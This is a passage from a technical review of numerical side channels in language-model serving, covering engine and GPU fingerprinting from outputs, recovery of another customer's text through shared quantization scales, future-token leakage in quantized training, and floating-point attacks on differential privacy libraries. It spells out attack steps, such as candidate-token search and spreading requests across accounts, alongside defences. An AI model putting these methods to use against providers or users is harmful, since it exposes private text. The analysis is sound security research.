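The service draws tokens at random when the temperature is above zero, so a single answer is weak evidence of which system produced it. For each prompt, the researchers collected 768 answers per system for training and used 50 new answers for each identification. The table gives the average accuracy over the three models.

| Component | Chance | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 0.9 |
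|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | 25% | 100% | 80% | 76% | 76% |
| Attention backend | 17% | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% |
| GPU | 33% | 100% | 78% | 59% | 58% |

The paper's introduction gives an accuracy of 76% to 80% in many configurations. These figures match the averages for the engine, but the other two components were much harder to identify at higher temperatures.

The chance rate is also too low a baseline for identifying the backend. FlashInfer works with three of the four engines and so appears in 9 of the 30 systems. If all systems occur equally often in the test, a classifier that always answers "FlashInfer" is right 30% of the time. One that knows the engine and guesses among the backends that engine supports is right 40% of the time. The 46% accuracy at temperature 0.9 is weak compared with these baselines.

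Accuracy varied widely between models, which the averages do not show. With Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 0.3, the method identified the backend in 99% of cases and the GPU in 98%. With Llama-3.2-3B at temperature 0.9, it identified the backend in 33% and the GPU in 47%. An attacker who can choose which of a provider's models to query would have a better chance with one whose output is more sensitive to the backend and GPU.

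Accuracy levelled off at 10 to 20 answers per prompt, or roughly 1,100 to 2,300 requests to the target for all 113 prompts. This is practical because most answers are short. Preparation requires far more answers, about 2.6 million for one model at one temperature (768 answers to each of 113 prompts on 30 systems).

Many APIs let the caller set the temperature, so an attacker can set it to zero. The lower figures matter mainly for chat products where the provider fixes the temperature.

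### What happens when the target differs from the references

Wimbauer and colleagues also tested how well the method works when the deployed system differs slightly from the training data. Accuracy stayed at about 99.7% when they changed the system prompt to one for a writing tutor, a travel guide or a personal trainer, provided that the attacker had extracted the prompt first.

Batch size had a larger effect. The researchers trained on batches of 32, 64 and 128 and tested on batches of 256, at temperature zero.

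| Model | Engine | Attention backend | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 97% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90% | 84% | 85% |
| Qwen3-4B | 99% | 77% | 68% |

The paper's description of the drop as marginal is fair for Qwen2.5-7B but not for Qwen3-4B, where the GPU classifier's error rate rose from zero to nearly one in three. Continuous batching also makes conditions on real servers less regular than in this test.

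In another test, the researchers left one component out of the training data and tested only on systems that contained it. For example, they trained on the H100 and L4 systems and tested on the A100 systems. The engine remained the easiest component to identify. An attacker may therefore still identify the engine when the GPU is unfamiliar, but will misidentify the GPU, as with the classifiers on log probabilities.

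Accuracy fell most when the target ran at a different sampling temperature from the training systems, dropping to between 38% and 49% for the engine, 30% and 38% for the backend, and 34% and 42% for the GPU. For the backend and GPU, this is hardly better than always guessing the most common one. An attacker can estimate the temperature by sending the same prompt repeatedly and measuring how much the answers vary, but would then have to collect new reference answers at that temperature.

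The study used one version of each engine, and an attacker may need new references after every release. The method is also of limited use for break-ins, because a security flaw usually affects only some versions, and an attacker who has identified vLLM still doesn't know whether the provider has installed the fix. With only a few popular engines, trying the known exploits one after another may be easier than identifying the engine first.

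All three models were small. Wimbauer and colleagues argue that this makes the test conservative because larger models do more arithmetic and so produce larger deviations. This is plausible, but a larger model could also put more probability on its top token, which would mean fewer near-ties.

### Rounding or other engine behaviour

The classifier uses any difference between the answers, whatever its cause, and engines differ in more than rounding. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five engines with a reference implementation on one H100, using the same models, prompts and number format, and greedy decoding. A reasoning model with 7 billion parameters solved from 62% to 78% of a set of school mathematics problems, depending on the engine.

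Much of this gap came from hidden default settings. The Ollama engine added an extra token to the start of the prompt and applied a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Removing the penalty raised accuracy by 11.67 percentage points. The fingerprinting study did not include Ollama, but it did include LMDeploy. Pape and colleagues found that LMDeploy also added a start token for this model, which lowered accuracy by 4.7 points.

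In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) ran three small models with greedy decoding and compared the benchmark scores from several frameworks with those from a reference. LangChain used the same engine and copy of the model as the reference and changed only how the prompt was prepared, but its scores differed significantly in 16 of 33 comparisons. vLLM, which has its own attention code, differed in 10, all of them with one Qwen model. Changing the prompt preparation thus affected more of the scores than changing the engine did.

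Settings can also vary without the user's knowledge. According to vLLM's documentation page *OpenAI compatible server*, the server by default uses the sampling settings recommended by the model's creator, if the model comes with a file that lists them. An engine that ignores the file would respond differently to the same request. Wimbauer and colleagues give the temperature they used but don't describe matching the other settings.

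The repetition prompts are the most vulnerable to this problem. A repetition penalty discourages a model from writing a sentence 100 times. A default limit on answer length could cut the answer short, since 100 copies of a twelve-word sentence require more than 1,000 tokens. In either case, the number of repetitions would reveal the engine even if rounding had no effect.

Tie-breaking is only partly a rounding effect, because rounding causes the tie but the engine's design determines how it is broken. Pape and colleagues found that when two logits are equal, PyTorch always chooses the token with the lower ID, while LMDeploy's choice depends on a race between parallel threads. Exact ties accounted for about half of the changed answers in the comparison of BF16 and FP16, so these rules could contribute noticeably to an engine's fingerprint.

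One result at higher temperatures also suggests that something other than rounding helps identify the engine. With Qwen3-4B, identification accuracy rose from 74% at temperature 0.3 to 85% at 0.9, although more randomness should make small deviations harder to detect. Differences in the engines' sampling code might explain the increase, but the study doesn't investigate this.

The GPU results are the best evidence for a true numerical side channel. The same combinations of engine and backend ran on all three GPUs, so a hidden default could explain the differences only if the engine adjusted it to the chip. Identification was still perfect at temperature zero. The evidence is also stronger because Llama-3.2-3B needed almost only yes-or-no questions, and one-word answers rule out effects such as length limits.

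A provider should care which of these causes produced the fingerprint, even though an attacker need not. If the cause is a default setting or a start token, the provider can easily align it with those of other engines. Wimbauer and colleagues' argument that fingerprinting is fundamentally hard to prevent applies only to the part of the fingerprint that comes from the arithmetic.

### Hiding the fingerprint in the text

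If everyone used the same standard inference system, the differences would disappear, but Wimbauer and colleagues consider this unrealistic because providers have different budgets, models and speed requirements. They suggest adding noise to the model's weights or inputs instead. To work, the noise must be strong enough to change some of the model's answers. They expect this to be acceptable for most everyday uses but possibly not for medical decisions or safety-critical control.

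The results at higher temperatures give a rough idea of how much noise a provider would need. Sampling at a temperature of 0.9 already adds a lot of random variation, yet average accuracy in identifying the engine was still 76%. An attacker can also average out noise that changes with each request by repeating the prompts.

Wimbauer and colleagues regard rate limits as the easiest defence to introduce without making the service less useful. A provider could limit the number and length of each customer's prompts. But at temperature zero, 113 short questions look like an ordinary day's use, so a limit low enough to stop them would also affect genuine customers. Length limits would stop the long-context prompts but hardly affect the attack on Llama-3.2-3B. An attacker can also spread the requests over several accounts. Rate limits are probably more effective when the service samples at random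 and the attack takes over a thousand requests.

A provider can also reduce the number of near-ties that rounding decides. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, trained models to leave wider gaps between the leading tokens. They wanted to stop batch size from changing the text, but wider gaps should also hide differences between GPUs. On school mathematics problems, the training reduced the share of changed answers from 53.8% to 38.1% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

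*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* describes a fix that requires no training. Whenever the top two logits are less than 0.001 apart, the software recalculates the model's last layer in FP32. In a test on 100 math problems, this raised the share of identical BF16 and FP16 answers from 41% to 63% and slowed the model by less than 4%. The benefit disappeared at batch sizes of 8 and above, so the fix would do little for a busy service.

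Switching from BF16 to FP16 may be a less demanding defense. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured deviations exactly one-eighth as large in FP16 as in BF16, as expected from its finer rounding. This should make one-word answers far less revealing, but Wimbauer and colleagues tested only BF16, so it is unclear how many more prompts an attacker would need. FP16 has a smaller range, however, and some models produce values too large for it.

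## Shared quantization scales: how one user's input alters another's output

The leaks described so far expose the provider's hardware and software, but quantization can also expose another customer's text. This can happen if a server computes one quantization scale from several customers' data, because one customer's numbers then change how the server rounds another's.

A server stores activations in a tensor, an array with one row for each token it is processing. Dynamic quantization computes scales at run time, either one from the whole tensor (per-tensor) or one from each row (per-token). When the server is generating answers, each row usually belongs to a different user, so users share a scale under per-tensor quantization but not under per-token quantization.

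### One scale for the whole batch

For 8-bit integers, the scale is the range of the data divided by 255. Per-tensor quantization computes the range and zero point from the whole array, while per-token quantization computes them separately for each row.

Suppose the smallest value in the array is 0, so the zero point is also 0. The observer's row contains the value 0.331 and has a maximum of 2.55. The table shows what happens to 0.331 as the maximum of another customer's row changes.

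| Maximum of the other row | Scale | Stored integer | Value after dequantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0.01 | 33 | 0.33 |
| 5.10 | 0.02 | 17 | 0.34 |
| 5.11 | 0.02004 | 17 | 0.3407 |

When the observer's own maximum sets the scale, the observer's output doesn't change, and the observer learns only that the other customer's row stayed below 2.55. Above 2.55, the other customer's maximum sets the scale. The stored integer is the same whether that maximum is 5.10 or 5.11, but the software multiplies the integer by the scale, so the result still differs. The observer does best with an input whose values are small, because the other customer then sets the scale more often.

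For FP8, the code in vLLM's *fp8 utils* computes the scale by dividing the largest absolute value by the largest FP8 number, with no zero point. In the common E4M3 format, that number is 448, and each number has only four significant bits. A maximum of 2.24 gives a scale of 0.005 and turns 0.331 into 0.32. A maximum of 3.36 turns it into 0.33, but 4.48 turns it into 0.32 again. Doubling the scale just shifts the exponent, so it affects only values near the bottom of the format's range. Other changes to the scale alter the rounding of ordinary values too.

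The observer sees only the model's output after many layers, not these intermediate values. Each layer computes its own scales, so the other customer's row may set the maximum in one layer, the minimum in the next and neither in a third. The resulting disturbances can partly cancel, but Foerster and colleagues argue that exact cancellation becomes less likely with every additional layer.

### Recovering another customer's text

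Foerster and colleagues used this effect to recover text from a victim's request in the same batch as the attacker's. The attacker sends an ordinary request and records the log probability of the top token at each step. The attacker must know which model is running and that it uses a shared scale.

The attack puts the victim's answer at risk rather than their prompt, because it targets decoding, when the server processes one new token per request in each pass. In a batch of two, one row then belongs to the attacker and the other to the victim, so the disturbance comes from a single unknown token. During prefill, many tokens from each prompt share the scale, and their effects are much harder to separate.

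The attacker finds each token by trial and error. Using a copy of the model, the attacker repeats the step with a candidate token t in the victim's place and calculates

Δ(t) = |ℓ(a, s) − ℓ(a, t)|

Here ℓ(a, s) is the log probability recorded when the attacker's token a shared the batch with the secret token s, and ℓ(a, t) is the value from the repetition. If t is the secret token, the repetition performs the same arithmetic and Δ is zero. The search accepts the first candidate with Δ below 0.000001, adds it to the recovered text and moves to the next position.

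Testing candidates in random order would take about 25,000 attempts per token, half of a typical 50,000-token vocabulary. The attacker can avoid most of these attempts by using the model itself to rank candidates by how likely they are to follow the text recovered so far.

If the model is open, the attacker can run all these repeated tests on their own computer after the conversation has ended, and the service receives only one ordinary request. If the model is closed, the attacker has to run them all through the service and also needs greedy decoding, so that the attacker's own answer is the same each time.

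The tests used three small language models. TinyStories-1M writes simple children's stories, while Pythia-70M and SmolLM2-135M are general-purpose models. The secrets were passages of up to 20 tokens from children's stories, Wikipedia articles and news reports.

| Model | Parameters | Secret text | Finished runs out of 100 | Correct tokens | Average tests per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | 1 million | Children's stories | 100 | 100% | 424 |
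| TinyStories-1M | 1 million | Wikipedia | 12 | 99.6% | 8,095 |
| TinyStories-1M | 1 million | News | 8 | 100% | 7,489 |
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | Wikipedia | 96 | 99.6% | 1,343 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 135 million | Wikipedia | 88 | 100% | 985 |

The first token took the most tests, about 5,000 to 7,000, because there was no earlier text to narrow the search. For each later token, TinyStories-1M needed 20 to 65 tests on children's stories, while the general-purpose models needed 200 to 2,500. Foerster and colleagues expect a real attack to need fewer tests, because the model itself generates the victim's answer and so tends to rank the right tokens highly.

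### How far the text results carry over

The accuracy figures cover only runs that finished within four hours. Foerster and colleagues describe the excluded runs as a small percentage, but they make up 196 of the 500 runs across the five settings, or 39%. Most come from the two settings in which TinyStories-1M ranked the words of Wikipedia articles or news reports. Only 12 and 8 runs finished in those settings.

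Leaving these runs out makes the attack look faster, because the average then excludes the most difficult passages. It may also make the attack look more accurate. A single wrong token corrupts the context for the next search, so perhaps no candidate will match. That search would run until the time limit, and the run would be left out of the results along with its error.

All runs used Intel Xeon processors of one generation. In the tests by Schlögl and colleagues, repeated inference on a given CPU platform always gave identical results. Such a strict threshold works because, under these conditions, the correct candidate reproduces the recorded log probability exactly. An attacker whose computer is in a different equivalence class from the server can't rely on this exact match. Cooper and colleagues measured a median BF16 shift between GPU types that is 63,000 times the threshold, though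 their figure is for the margin between two tokens.

A looser threshold would accept more wrong tokens. Pythia-70M had an error rate of 0.4% with 1,343 tests per token, so a wrong candidate passed about 3 times in a million tests. If false matches increase in proportion to the threshold, making it 100 times looser would produce a false match for about a third of all tokens. The attacker would therefore do better to find out which platform the server uses, perhaps with the fingerprinting methods described earlier, and rent the same one.

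The most serious gap between the experiment and a real conversation is that the experiment has no prompt. When a model processes the tenth word of an answer, its activations depend on everything before that word, including the victim's question and any hidden system prompt. The attack rebuilds this context only from tokens it has already recovered, which works in the experiment because nothing precedes the secret passage. In a real chat, the attacker would test each candidate word without the prompt, so even the correct word would produce different activations and probably no match. The attacker would have to know the prompt or guess it exactly. This might be possible for an automated service that sends the same request many times, but not for most private conversations.

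The small size of the models affects how much computation the method needs more than whether it works in principle. SmolLM2-135M has about a sixtieth of the parameters of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Zhang and colleagues used. Larger models usually have more layers and so more scales, which should make each token's disturbance more distinctive. But each test on a larger model requires more computation, and a 20-token passage took nearly 20,000 tests on SmolLM2-135M.

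### Images on and off the list

Foerster and colleagues also attacked three classifiers of handwritten digits: a simple network with three convolutional layers, ResNet18 and ResNet50. The attacker's image shares a batch of two with the victim's, and the attacker sees all ten logits for their own image. The attacker then repeats the run with images from the 10,000-image MNIST test set in place of the victim's, and picks the one that gives logits closest to the originals.

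When the victim's image was in the set, the attack identified it in 58 of 60 trials. Both failures occurred with the simple network when the attacker's image was chosen at random. An attacker's image with large activations can set the scales in every layer by itself, so that the victim's image has no effect on them. When the researchers instead chose an attacker's image with small activations in many layers, the attack succeeded every time.

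The researchers then removed the victim's image from the set and tried to infer only which digit it showed. The closest remaining image showed the right digit in 16% of 50 runs on the simple network, 14% on ResNet18 and 10% on ResNet50, compared with 10% by chance. Even 16% is not good evidence that the attack worked, since guessing gets at least 8 of 50 right about 12% of the time. Using the three closest images, or grouping the 100 closest by the similarity of their scales, did not help much.

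This failure is surprising because the scales do contain information about the digit. In ResNet50, when the researchers compared images by their scales in every layer, on average more than half of an image's ten nearest neighbours showed the same digit. Their explanation is that the attacker sees only how the scales changed the final logits of a different image, and two images with similar scales can change those logits in different ways.

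The disturbance therefore works much like a checksum, which can confirm an exact match but gives little indication of how close a wrong guess was. This suits text, because the right token is always in an open model's public vocabulary. There is no such list for private photographs, but an attacker with an identical copy of a known image, such as a leaked document, could still check whether a customer had submitted it.

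### Whether larger batches reduce to two inputs

All these experiments used a batch of two. Foerster and colleagues argue that this is not a major restriction, because an attacker can fill the other N − 1 places in a batch of N with identical copies of one input. The argument is correct for the scale, since identical rows have the same maximum and minimum, so 63 copies affect it no more than one does.

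It is difficult for the attacker to occupy all the other places in the batch, because the server's scheduler assigns them and, on a busy service, other customers are waiting for the same places. Foerster and colleagues plausibly assume that two requests stay in the same batch until one of them finishes, but with continuous batching other requests can join or leave after any token. The attacker's copies may also start at different times and so be at different points in their answers. Their rows would then differ, and the attacker would have to work out how they were aligned before repeating the calculation.

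With two other customers in the batch, the attacker has to find two unknown tokens at once. A vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 2.5 billion pairs. Even if the attacker considers only the 1,000 most likely tokens for each customer, they have a million pairs to test. At the false-match rate estimated above for Pythia-70M, about three wrong pairs would pass the threshold along with the right one.

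Some tokens would be unrecoverable even with unlimited computing power, because a shared scale depends only on the largest and smallest values in the batch. A customer whose row supplies neither value in any layer has no effect on the scales, and this becomes more likely as more customers share the batch.

Foerster and colleagues stress that any input in a larger batch can still influence the shared scale. This is a good reason for providers to avoid shared scales, but much weaker evidence that someone could read text from a batch shared by 64 customers, particularly since live services already return different log probabilities for identical requests.

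### Which software shares a scale

The same study surveyed the popular frameworks and found four with settings that compute one activation scale for the whole batch.

| Software | Setting | Number format | Shared scale, according to the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Online FP8 quantization | FP8 | By default |
| SGLang | Per-tensor FP8 through the torchao library | FP8 | Only if the operator selects it |
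| ONNX Runtime | The function quantize_dynamic() | INT8 | By default |
| PyTorch | Per-tensor setting of its quantization tools | FP8 or INT8 | By default |

The study's formulas are for INT8, but the affected settings in vLLM and SGLang use FP8. FP8 scales also depend on the whole batch, though the study's success rates may not apply directly to FP8.

The entry for vLLM is too broad. According to vLLM's *Online Quantization*, as of October 2026, the per-tensor FP8 scheme uses per-token scaling for the activations of linear layers on Nvidia's Ada and Hopper GPUs because this is faster. These GPUs include the widely used H100. vLLM's source code from before the study already chose per-token scales wherever CUTLASS, Nvidia's library for matrix operations, supports FP8. Foerster and colleagues cite documentation that they accessed in February 2025, which may explain the difference.

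According to older vLLM documentation, the same mode quantizes only the weights on the A100 and other cards of its generation. The activations stay in a 16-bit format, so they have no scale to share. A provider using vLLM to serve an ordinary model on A100s or H100s was therefore probably not exposed even when the study appeared in April 2026.

Where CUTLASS does not support FP8, the code falls back on a per-tensor scale. This fallback presumably applies to AMD's GPUs. vLLM's *PTPC-FP8* (2025) introduced a per-token alternative for them, but the operator has to select it.

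The other case is a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token to a few specialised sub-networks. In vLLM's June 2026 source code, the expert layers still get a dynamic per-tensor scale unless the operator chooses static scales or the model uses separate scales for small blocks of numbers. This may be the most important remaining exposure, because many of the largest open models have expert layers. Foerster and colleagues did not test such a model, and it is unclear how well their attack would work if only some of the layers used shared scales.

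In May 2025, SGLang's documentation offered per-tensor and per-row versions of the torchao setting. By December 2026, its quantization page no longer listed either. SGLang's 8-bit modes for models with compressed weights use per-token activation scales. A newer 4-bit format has two versions, one with per-token activation scales and one with per-tensor activation scales. The documentation does not specify whether the software computes the per-tensor scale at run time or fixes it in advance, and only a run-time scale could leak information between users.

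There is no sign of a change in the two general-purpose frameworks. A 2024 version of ONNX Runtime's *Quantize ONNX Models* confirms that the function calculates the scale and zero point for activations at run time. The PyTorch entry relies on documentation that Foerster and colleagues accessed in February 2025. Developers often use these frameworks to run a model for a single user, so the batch contains nobody else's data. The risk arises when a service combines requests from several customers in one batch.

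### Why per-token scales close the channel

With per-token scales, the observer's scale in the worked example is 0.01 in all three cases, because the formula uses only the observer's own row. A linear layer multiplies each row by the weights separately, and attention combines only rows from the same request. So if the other customer's data has not affected the observer's row before a layer, it can't affect the row after that layer either. Since this is true of every layer, the scales carry no information from one customer to the other.

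The number of requests in the batch can still change the order of additions, but the contents of those requests do not affect it. Other leaks within a batch have different causes and would remain. Yona and colleagues (2024) stole prompts by exploiting how expert routing handles ties, and Küchler and colleagues (2025) stole data through a backdoor in the model's architecture.

Static scales, which Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM uses by default in its FP8 mode, are equally safe, and so are methods that quantize only the weights.

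Per-token scales have few disadvantages. A single large value in one customer's row makes the shared grid coarser for everyone, so separate scales usually give more accurate results. They can also be faster, because the GPU's parallel units have to exchange results and wait for one another to find the maximum of the whole array, but not to find the maximum of each row. On AMD's GPUs, vLLM's per-token option ran about as fast as other FP8 methods and came much closer to the accuracy of the original BF16 model. Shared scales seem to remain in use mainly because some older software and hardware routines accept only one scale.

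A batch-invariant mode also has to avoid shared scales, since by definition other requests must not affect an output. In this mode, if vLLM has only a per-tensor routine for an ordinary FP8 layer, it converts the weights back to BF16 and leaves the activations unquantized.

### Leaks from later tokens to earlier ones

A shared scale can also carry information between tokens of a single text. This matters mainly in training, when a model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. To save time, the software processes the whole text in one pass and uses a causal mask to hide later tokens from earlier positions.

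Newer formats divide activations into small blocks, typically of 32 numbers, with one scale per block. In the last step of attention, each position adds up the "value" numbers of the tokens it may attend to, and each block of these numbers spans 32 successive tokens. The mask removes later tokens' values from the sum, but those values still affect the block's scale.

*A Masked Future Is Not a Hidden Future* (2026) gives an example in which tokens 32 to 63 share a block. Token 32 has a value of 2^−20, about one millionth, and all other values are zero. Position 47 gives equal weight to tokens 0 to 47, so its output should be 2^−20 / 48. The block's scale is 2^−28, which is small enough to preserve token 32's value. If the value at token 55 changes from 0 to 1, the scale rises to 2^−8. At that scale, token 32's value is too small for FP8 and rounds to zero, so the output at position 47 also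 becomes zero, even though it should not depend on token 55.

Models can learn to use this signal. In MatX's *Future leakage in block-quantized attention* (January 2026), Mishra, Pope and colleagues trained two billion-parameter models with 4-bit attention. One had the leak. The other avoided it by using unquantized numbers wherever the current position and the token it attended to fell in the same block, the only place the leak can occur. The table gives their average loss on new text, where lower is better.

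| Model | Whole text in one pass | One token at a time |
|---|---|---|
| With the leak | 2.56 | 2.66 |
| Without the leak | 2.64 | 2.64 |

During training, the leaky model's loss began to fall suspiciously fast. The model had come to rely on rounding errors that contained information about upcoming tokens. It appeared to be better than the other model when it processed the whole text at once, but it did worse when it generated text one token at a time, because there were no later tokens to leak.

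*Accurate INT8 Training Through Dynamic Block-Level Fallback* (2025) had already reported the same problem with an earlier training method called Jetfire, whose blocks covered 32 tokens by 32 numbers. With the leak blocked, Jetfire's perplexity (e raised to the average loss, so lower is better) was 26.08, compared with 14.26 for the paper's own method. *FLAMIA* (2026) calls using one scale for a whole tensor the extreme case, because a later token can then change every earlier output. It gives each token its own scale in blocks that contain both visible and hidden tokens. It also warns that measuring the loss with the training software alone is not enough to detect the leak, because the same leaked information improves the test result.

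These experiments support the claim that a scale contains usable information about the tokens that share it, although they involve no second customer. The models learned to use this information during training without being designed to. The experiments also show that smaller blocks are not automatically safe, because a Jetfire block that covered rows from two customers would leak information between them. In vLLM's block-wise FP8 scheme, each block contains 128 activations from a single token, so customers don't share a scale.

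## Rounded additions that reveal a hidden number

The floating-point grid can reveal a secret number because its spacing grows with the size of the numbers. When software adds something to the secret and rounds the sum, the result depends on where the sum falls on the grid, and so on the secret's absolute size. This happens even though the grid is fixed, whereas a shared scale leaks because one customer's data changes the grid on which the server rounds another's.

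*Are We There Yet?* (Jin, McMurtry and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a puzzle. A computer subtracts y from z in double precision (a 64-bit format with 53 significant bits) and gets 0.1234567890004. The task is to determine whether y is 0, 2,000 or 20,000. Near 2,000, neighbouring numbers in this format are about 0.0000000000002 apart. The format contains 2000.1234567890003 and 2000.1234567890006 but no number between them, so no z near 2,000 gives this difference. The gaps are wider near 20,000, and no z there gives it either. Therefore y must be 0, even though z is not given.

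### Noise that fails to hide a statistic

Researchers first exploited this effect against differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about a database without revealing any one person's record. Suppose databases D and D′ differ in one person's record, and M is the randomised program that answers queries. The program is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers,

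Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S]

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 0.1, no set of answers may be more than about 10.5% likelier for one database than for the other. Any answer that is possible for one database must therefore also be possible for the other.

The standard technique, the Laplace mechanism, adds random noise to the true statistic. The scale of the noise is λ = sensitivity / ε, where the sensitivity is the most that one person's record can change the statistic. For a count, the sensitivity is 1. To generate the noise, the software typically draws a random number U between 0 and 1, computes λ · ln(U) and picks a random sign.

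*On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) shows that the differential privacy guarantee from adding random noise to an answer breaks in floating-point arithmetic. In a simpler case that the paper uses to explain the idea, the noise is always an even number, so anyone can tell a count of 100 from 101 by checking whether the noisy answer is even, however large the noise is.

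Real noise has a less obvious pattern. Random number generators return only some of the floating-point numbers between 0 and 1, often just the multiples of 2^−53. The logarithm maps these to an irregular set of values, producing some floating-point numbers several times and others never. Adding the true count shifts these values and rounds them again, so different counts lead to different sets of possible answers.

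Mironov gives an example with λ = 3 and a true count of either 0 or 1. The answer 1.5 + 2·2^−52 is possible only if the count is 1, and the next floating-point number, 1.5 + 3·2^−52, is possible only if the count is 0. Either answer rules out one of the two databases, which breaks the guarantee for every ε.

A single answer often rules out the wrong count. For λ up to 3, the chance of this was nearly 100% with little noise and never fell below 35% with more. Adding far more noise hardly helps. With λ = 1,000,000 and counts of 100 and 101, the chance was still almost 40%, even though ε was only a millionth.

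This matters because query systems limit the total ε that an analyst may use. Mironov attacked PINQ, a query system that could report how many records begin with a given string. He repeated the query for each possible first character until only one count remained possible, then added another character to each string that occurred and continued. He reconstructed a database of 18,000 records with fewer than 1,000 queries and a total ε below a millionth.

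All four general-purpose systems of the time (PINQ, Airavat, Fuzz and GUPT) used a vulnerable method of generating noise. Some of their designers had tried to block leaks through timing and stored state, but this leak was in the published answer. *Preserving differential privacy under finite-precision semantics* (2013) reports an independent discovery of a similar attack.

### Why the obvious repairs fail

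Rounding the noise before adding it, for example to a multiple of 2^−32, removes its telltale last digits. This works for counts of 0 and 1, but it fails if the two possible statistics differ by 2^−33, because their answers then fall into two sets with no overlap and a single answer reveals which statistic is true.

Even if the noise can take every floating-point value, the published answer can reveal the true count. Suppose the answer lies between 0 and 1/2. If the count is 0, the answer can be any floating-point number in that range. If the count is 1, the noise must lie between −1 and −1/2, where floating-point numbers are more widely spaced, so the answer must be a multiple of 2^−53. An answer that is not a multiple of 2^−53 therefore reveals that the count was 0.

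Mironov's own fix, the snapping mechanism, rounds the sum instead of the noise. It limits the statistic to the range from −B to B, adds the noise, rounds the result to the nearest multiple of Λ, the smallest power of two that is at least λ, and then limits it to the same range. With λ = 3, for example, every answer within the range is a multiple of 4. The possible answers are the same for every database, and each combines the probabilities of so many finer values that the irregularities nearly average out.

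For a statistic with sensitivity 1, Mironov proves that ε rises only from 1/λ to (1 + 2^−49·B)/λ if B lies between λ and 2^46·λ. The rounding adds an error of at most Λ/2, which is less than λ. The proof assumes that the software rounds logarithms correctly, which ordinary math libraries don't always do. IBM includes the snapping mechanism in its diffprivlib library and recommends installing the crlibm package for the most faithful implementation.

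### Later attacks on privacy libraries

Many programs, especially those that train neural networks, use Gaussian noise instead. Jin and colleagues found that the usual generators of this noise also leave detectable patterns. The generator in the Go programming language normally returns a random whole number multiplied by one of 128 constants from its public source code. An attacker can test a guess at the true statistic by subtracting the guess from the published answer and dividing the difference by each constant. If no result is a whole number, the guess is almost certainly wrong.

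Other generators produce two noise values at a time, s₁ and s₂, from a pair of random numbers that are multiples of 1/R. In one common version, exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2) · R² must be a whole number. To check this, the attacker needs both noisy outputs and must try neighbouring values, because the computation introduces its own rounding errors.

Jin and colleagues tested the attacks on a count that was either 0 or 1. With Go's generator, the attacker could decide between the two in at least 76% of cases, and at least 99% of those decisions were right. With the generators in NumPy and PyTorch, the attacker could decide in 1.7% to 92.8% of cases, depending on the settings, and at least 89% of those decisions were right.

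They also attacked Opacus, Facebook's library for training neural networks with differential privacy. Opacus adds noise to the gradients so that they don't reveal whether a training batch contained a particular example. For a small network with 26,010 parameters, an observer of one batch's noisy gradients could tell whether a certain image was in the batch with up to 92.56% accuracy, compared with 50% by guessing. More noise made this easier. But the attack worked only if that image showed one digit and all the others in the batch showed a different one. With ordinary mixed batches, it did no better than guessing.

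In *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries*, Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues (2022) found that libraries calculate the sensitivity of a sum as if the arithmetic were exact, even though rounding can magnify one person's contribution. This is a more basic problem, which arises before the software adds any noise.

BF16 gives a simple example of their construction. Suppose a database contains five numbers between 1.015625 and 1.0234375, so that changing one of them should change the total by at most 0.0078125. Four of them are 1.015625 and add up to exactly 4.0625. Between 4 and 8, BF16 numbers are 0.03125 apart. If the fifth number is also 1.015625, the exact total of 5.078125 lies halfway between two BF16 numbers and rounds down to 5.0625. If it is 1.0234375, the exact total of 5.0859375 rounds up to 5.09375. The computed total therefore changes by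 0.03125, four times the change the library allows for, so the library adds only a quarter of the noise required.

With n numbers, the change can be n − 1 times too large. Mironov had already warned that rounding could increase the sensitivity of a sum and suggested Kahan summation, which tracks the digits lost to rounding. Kahan summation doesn't help here, because the error arises when the final total is rounded to fit the number format.

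Casacuberta and colleagues attacked Google's and IBM's libraries, OpenDP, and Chorus. In one experiment with ε = 0.5, they identified which of two databases had produced the answer in all but 3 of 20,000 runs. If the guarantee had held, no method could have been right more than about 62% of the time.

Real databases rarely contain such convenient numbers, but an analyst who can write custom queries can create them. The query replaces each person's data with a chosen constant, and one person's constant depends on a sensitive yes-or-no entry. The noisy total then reveals that entry. The attack is therefore a greater threat to systems that answer outsiders' queries than to statistics that an agency publishes once.

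### Where the repairs stand

After learning of the problem, the maintainers of all the affected libraries said they were working on it. Casacuberta and colleagues recommend converting the data to integers, summing them, adding integer noise and converting only the final result back to floating point. Integer sums need no rounding, so the calculated sensitivity is correct as long as the software also prevents overflow.

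Google's library draws its noise from a discrete distribution and rounds to a fixed grid. *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (2022) points out that the operator must choose the grid in advance and that the method is hard to extend to other mechanisms. The paper describes further attacks on existing libraries and proposes noise that matches an ideal real-valued sample rounded up to the next floating-point number.

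Some repairs have introduced a timing leak. Jin and colleagues found that two generators of discrete noise, one of them Google's, took longer to produce larger values, so an observer with a precise clock could estimate the noise and subtract it.

Proving that code is safe has taken much longer than finding the flaw. *Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit* (Susag and Hsu, 2026) presents a tool that calculates every possible output of a program and its exact probability. The tool reproduces Mironov's attack and gives the first automated proof that an implementation of the snapping mechanism is differentially private. Both results are for half precision, whereas the libraries typically use double precision, which has 2^48 times as many bit patterns.

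### The number that probabilities hide

In the attack by Chen and Gong, the observer chooses the number added to the secret, whereas in differential privacy the software adds a random number that the observer doesn't know. The secret is a language model's logit, and the added number is a logit bias, a setting that lets users encourage or suppress particular tokens.

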